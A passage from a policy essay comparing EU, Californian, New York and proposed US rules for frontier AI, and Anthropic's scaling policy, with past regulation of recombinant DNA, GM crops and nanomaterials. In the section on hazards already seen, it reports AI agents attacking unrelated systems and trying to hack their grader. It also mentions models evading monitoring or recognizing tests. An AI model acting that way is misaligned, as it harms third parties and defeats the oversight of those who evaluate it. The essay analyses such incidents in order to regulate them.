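Vermeer found that governments have generally had more success controlling physical things than information. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s, but determined users abroad got it anyway. The restrictions also led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" options into security standards. This created lock-in, and experts were still finding vulnerabilities linked to the practice in 2023, more than 20 years after the restrictions ended. For AI, the obvious physical thing to control is the supply of advanced chips, which several of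 the proposals in Hatz's review would control much as nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium.

Model weights can be copied, and nobody can recall them once they are published. This weakens the lesson that containment lets research continue safely, and strengthens the European argument for examining a product before release. But most people use frontier models through the developer's own servers, where the company can change or withdraw a model within hours, far more easily than American firms could remove StarLink from the maize supply. A regulator could therefore be much stricter about publishing or protecting weights than about offering a model as a service.

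### Rivalry between states

Vermeer notes that the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar joined the consensus. An AI pause today would need agreement from governments that regard the technology as a source of military and economic power. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

People draw opposite conclusions from that short lead. Abiri thinks it is foolish to sacrifice safety for an advantage that will disappear so soon. Amodei thinks democracies must not lose the lead by stopping. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, so a lead of a few months could not be enough and a deal with China is probably necessary. The disagreement depends mostly on how long safety research will take, which nobody knows.

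Nuclear history is a more useful comparison here than genetic engineering, but it is not very encouraging. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In one account that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. There has been some progress on AI. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

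Rivalry makes it harder to apply the lesson that a profession can pause its work by itself. The European Community legislated in 1990 because separate national rules become harder to reconcile as industries adapt to them, and rivalry strengthens that reason.

### Hazards already seen

The Berg letter acknowledged that the risks it described had not been demonstrated. In 2024, Vermeer wrote that descriptions of AI catastrophes were still less detailed and rigorous than descriptions of nuclear catastrophes.

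The evidence has changed since then. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes in his first essay that the targets were unrelated to the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less serious incidents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

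This makes recombinant DNA a weaker reason to expect fears about AI to fade. Biologists made millions of altered bacteria without a known accident, while AI companies have already seen some of the behaviour they worried about. Long carbon nanotubes may be the better comparison, because they proved hazardous to mice before anyone knew how much harm they would do outside the experiment. Amodei's forecast is similarly uncertain, because it assumes that agents will become much more capable before developers learn to control them.

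The incidents also give researchers specific events to study, which biologists did not have in 1974. Biologists waited nearly five years for the polyoma results, but AI companies can recreate the conditions of the Hugging Face attack with each new model before releasing it. A regulator could require them to publish the results of these tests.

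## What current frontier AI rules do about timing

Most of the frontier AI rules in force in December 2026 require companies to explain how they look for dangerous abilities and to report serious accidents. Few specify which tests to run. The rules differ more in what makes a model subject to them and in who can change them if they turn out to be wrong.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

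The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by intended use, so software for screening job applicants would have faced strict requirements and a spam filter almost none. This works for a system with one purpose, but a large language model has many possible uses, and its developer could truthfully have said that it intended none of the listed ones.

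OpenAI released ChatGPT while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, says the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models". Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models and adopted the Act in June 2024. Slow lawmaking helped here, because if the Act had passed in 2022, lawmakers would have had to reopen a finished law. They took eight years after the Court's ruling to do that for gene-edited plants.

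The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as test scores and the number of users.

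The Commission can change the number as algorithms and hardware improve, but changing the duties takes new legislation. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to object to a new number, or six if either asks for more time.

Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and the public sees much less of it. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another adequate way of complying. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed the Commission's power to approve such codes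 by a formal legal act, because the codes have limited legal effect. That leaves one fewer step between revising a code and using it.

These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore lets companies release a general-purpose model without permission but can order its withdrawal later. This approach works much better for models that companies run on their own servers than for models whose weights have been published.

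### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The amendment delayed the part of the Act that the Commission had drafted first. Duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and will now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the recitals, the European Union blamed late technical standards and late national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company can follow a standard to show that it complies. Without one, it has to guess what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to begin work in 2023, before lawmakers agreed on the final text, and to finish by April 2025. The bodies work by consensus among national delegations,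 and they had little established practice to write down.

The NIH had a similar problem in 1976, when it required weakened bacteria that nobody had yet certified. It made biologists wait until the bacteria were certified, whereas the EU delayed its rule because the standards weren't ready.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act much faster than they amended the GMO law. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. That deadline probably explains the speed, because companies wanted relief before it passed and officials did not want to enforce duties that few companies knew how to meet.

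*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, is nearly right in stating that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. They kept the duties on general-purpose models and the date for enforcing them, but weakened an existing duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. They also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. "Nudification" apps had spread since lawmakers adopted the Act, so the bans tightened the law against a harm that was already visible.

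A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Postponing the duties gives companies another 16 months to put such systems on the market for uses such as recruitment. Some of those systems may stay exempt for years, much as American plants kept their exemptions after a court struck down the rule that granted them.

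### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). "Large" developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more duties.

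A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

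According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer therefore has to describe its tests but can largely choose which ones to run. The EPA's 2017 reporting rule on nanomaterials had a similar weakness.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so the attack probably did not qualify as a loss of control. Regulators would learn more from a rule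 that covered near misses, especially since they hope the accidents covered now will never happen.

Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but only the Legislature can change them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm briefing, notes that more models may cross the threshold as computing improves, which would bring in developers the law was not meant for.

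The opposite problem, that the threshold could miss capable models, may be more serious. Anthropic's safety policy includes an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take about 10^25 in just over two years, far below California's threshold. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

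The law also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city could therefore no longer pass its own ordinance on this, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for recombinant DNA research in 1977.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March, brought the law close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations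 at a cost of over $100 million. The final law follows California's definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, large developers must establish and publish safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Legislators corrected the law nine months before it takes effect on 1 January 2027, when few businesses had organised themselves around it. The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department can probably work out reporting details without another vote, though the threshold itself is in the statute.

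### Federal preemption and the three bills

Congress could override both state laws, and the federal government has been trying to limit such laws for a year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or find another way to limit it.

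A draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the clause could cover three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the Act's mandatory safety frameworks and independent checks, but objected that it would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

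Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares it with two rivals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how early the government would step in:

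- The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the EU does for GMOs.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

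If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would then start work on models far more capable than those Congress had debated. But a regulator needs time to hire people who can judge frontier models, and evaluators who started sooner might not know what to look for.

Some supporters of the July FRONTIER Act hoped to avoid the problem by relying on private verifiers. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Private verifiers can change their methods without waiting for a legislature. But their independence depends on who chooses and pays them, and a developer will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

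### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic wrote graded rules for itself in September 2023, before any of these laws existed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that biosafety levels inspired its AI Safety Levels. Biosafety levels are today's version of the P1 to P4 laboratories in the 1976 NIH Guidelines. A chess program was at level 1, and more capable models needed stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

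The NIH could describe a P4 laboratory in detail because a few already existed. Anthropic described its safety levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them.

Anthropic did learn more, but much of it was discouraging. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The British farm-scale trials of GM crops had a milder version of this problem.

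Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still uses safety levels to describe its present safeguards, but for future models it considers fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid" and prefers that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, with some redactions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and lists ways this could be wrong, for example if its models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. California's law requires far less detail.

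Anthropic can also change the policy alone. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. By December 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions in just over three years, five of them between February and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It revised the policy faster during those months than the NIH ever revised the Guidelines.

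Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened it. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, reasoning that rushed tests were worse (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and it activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time that month. The reasons Anthropic gave for both decisions may have been good, but Anthropic itself judged whether they were.

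Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace is close to that rate, but it is uncertain and uses a different baseline, so it does not establish whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic makes that decision itself. If it has crossed the threshold, the policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report.

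### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence required | How it can change | Who can block a change | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test results, risk assessments and incident reports, mostly for the AI Office | The Commission can amend the threshold, but the duties need new legislation | Parliament or the Council | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
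| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Technical documents and proof of compliance | Mostly new legislation | The Commission, Parliament or enough national governments | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Public frameworks and model reports, confidential incident reports | New legislation, after yearly recommendations | Either chamber or the governor | January 2026 |
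| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Public safety protocols, incident reports to the state | New legislation for the definitions, agency rules for details | Either chamber or the governor | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Frontier models, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluations | Act of Congress | Either chamber or the president | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model, which needs approval | Evaluations before release | Act of Congress | Either chamber or the president | Not enacted |
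| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier development, including work before release | Evaluations by officials inside companies | Act of Congress | Either chamber or the president | Mostly 18 months after enactment |
| Anthropic's policy | Dangerous abilities, as Anthropic judges them | Public risk reports, partly redacted | A decision by the company | Anthropic's board | September 2023 |

### A model that becomes dangerous after its first release

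Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, a little below the EU's threshold, and releases it after finding nothing alarming. Six months later, the company uses another 4 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, and the model becomes much better at finding flaws in software. Then, without any more training, the company lets the model work a hundred times longer on each problem, which enables it to break into well-defended networks.

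The later training brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That crosses the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and start meeting the heavier duties. In California and New York, the same model is at about an eighth of the threshold, so the later training triggers no new duties.

None of the three laws counts the extra computation used when the model runs towards its threshold. This matters less in the EU, because the model has already crossed the threshold and the company must keep assessing its risks. If the company had skipped the extra training, the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities, but someone would first have to notice them. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

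The answer changes again if the company published the weights and another firm did the extra training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm generally takes on a developer's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training computation, so the firm in this example, which used half, would generally take them on. California's definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the firm itself used, or planned to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a small firm could make an existing frontier model more dangerous without coming under the law.

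Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too early unless the company also needed approval for major updates. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be more likely to notice the change. All three bills would let the government block the model, but officials would first need evidence that it was dangerous.

Anthropic's policy should do best here because its thresholds concern what a model can do, however it came to do it. But a capability threshold catches only the capabilities it names, and Anthropic's four cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers breaking into networks, although Anthropic could add that to a risk report.

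### Which design choices the older record supports

The best-supported choice is to require evidence as a condition of selling or using a technology. Compulsory reporting in France revealed far more about who was making nanomaterials than voluntary reporting did in Britain. The EU, California and New York have all made some reporting compulsory. But the French experience also showed that companies can fill a register with descriptions too poor to use, which is the main objection to this approach. California's law could have the same problem because developers choose what to measure. A regulator could require every developer to answer a few specific questions, such as whether its agents will attack outside systems to complete a task. That would make the answers comparable, though it might draw developers' attention away from dangers the questions don't cover.

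Good evidence also supports a written revision procedure, mainly the change in the NIH's pace after 1978. The procedure has to end in a decision, but California's yearly review produces only a recommendation that the Legislature may ignore. On METR's current trend, time horizons would also grow tenfold between reviews. But easy revision may mostly help people who want weaker rules. The NIH mostly loosened its rules, which was safe because the danger biologists feared turned out to be tiny. An AI regulator might do better to let officials tighten a rule at once and review it afterwards, as the US Department of Agriculture did with crops that made industrial chemicals, but require published evidence before they loosen one.

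The mutagenesis case and the nanomaterial definition moderately support combining a simple numerical trigger with a power to add or remove individual models. The EU does this for general-purpose models, while California and New York rely mostly on the number. Developers can reasonably object that they need to know which rules will apply before an expensive training run, and that officials may use their discretion politically. California's Legislature had this in mind when it told the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold meets both criteria fairly well, while a judgement about capabilities meets them badly. The EU's combination still seems better to me than either alone, because the threshold covers ordinary cases and officials need to use their discretion only for exceptions.

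The record is less clear on requiring approval before release. The case for it is strongest for published weights, which nobody can take back. But none of the three histories includes a release that proved disastrous, so we can't tell from them how many disasters approval prevents. Approval can also fail through delay, as when officials stopped European GM crops for years without ever deciding to ban them. A law like the MONITOR Act would therefore need a deadline by which the regulator had to approve or refuse a model and give its reasons. But under a strict deadline, officials may approve or refuse a model without understanding it.

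Lawmakers should also be wary of duties that depend on technical tools nobody has made yet. Such duties caused trouble when the NIH's bacteria were uncertified, when official chemical tests might not work on nanoparticles, and when the AI Act's standards were missing. This evidence is only suggestive, because the causes differed. But if lawmakers always wait for standards, the companies that help write them can delay the law by working slowly. The NIH avoided waiting in 1975 by using the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules while its committee wrote the Guidelines.
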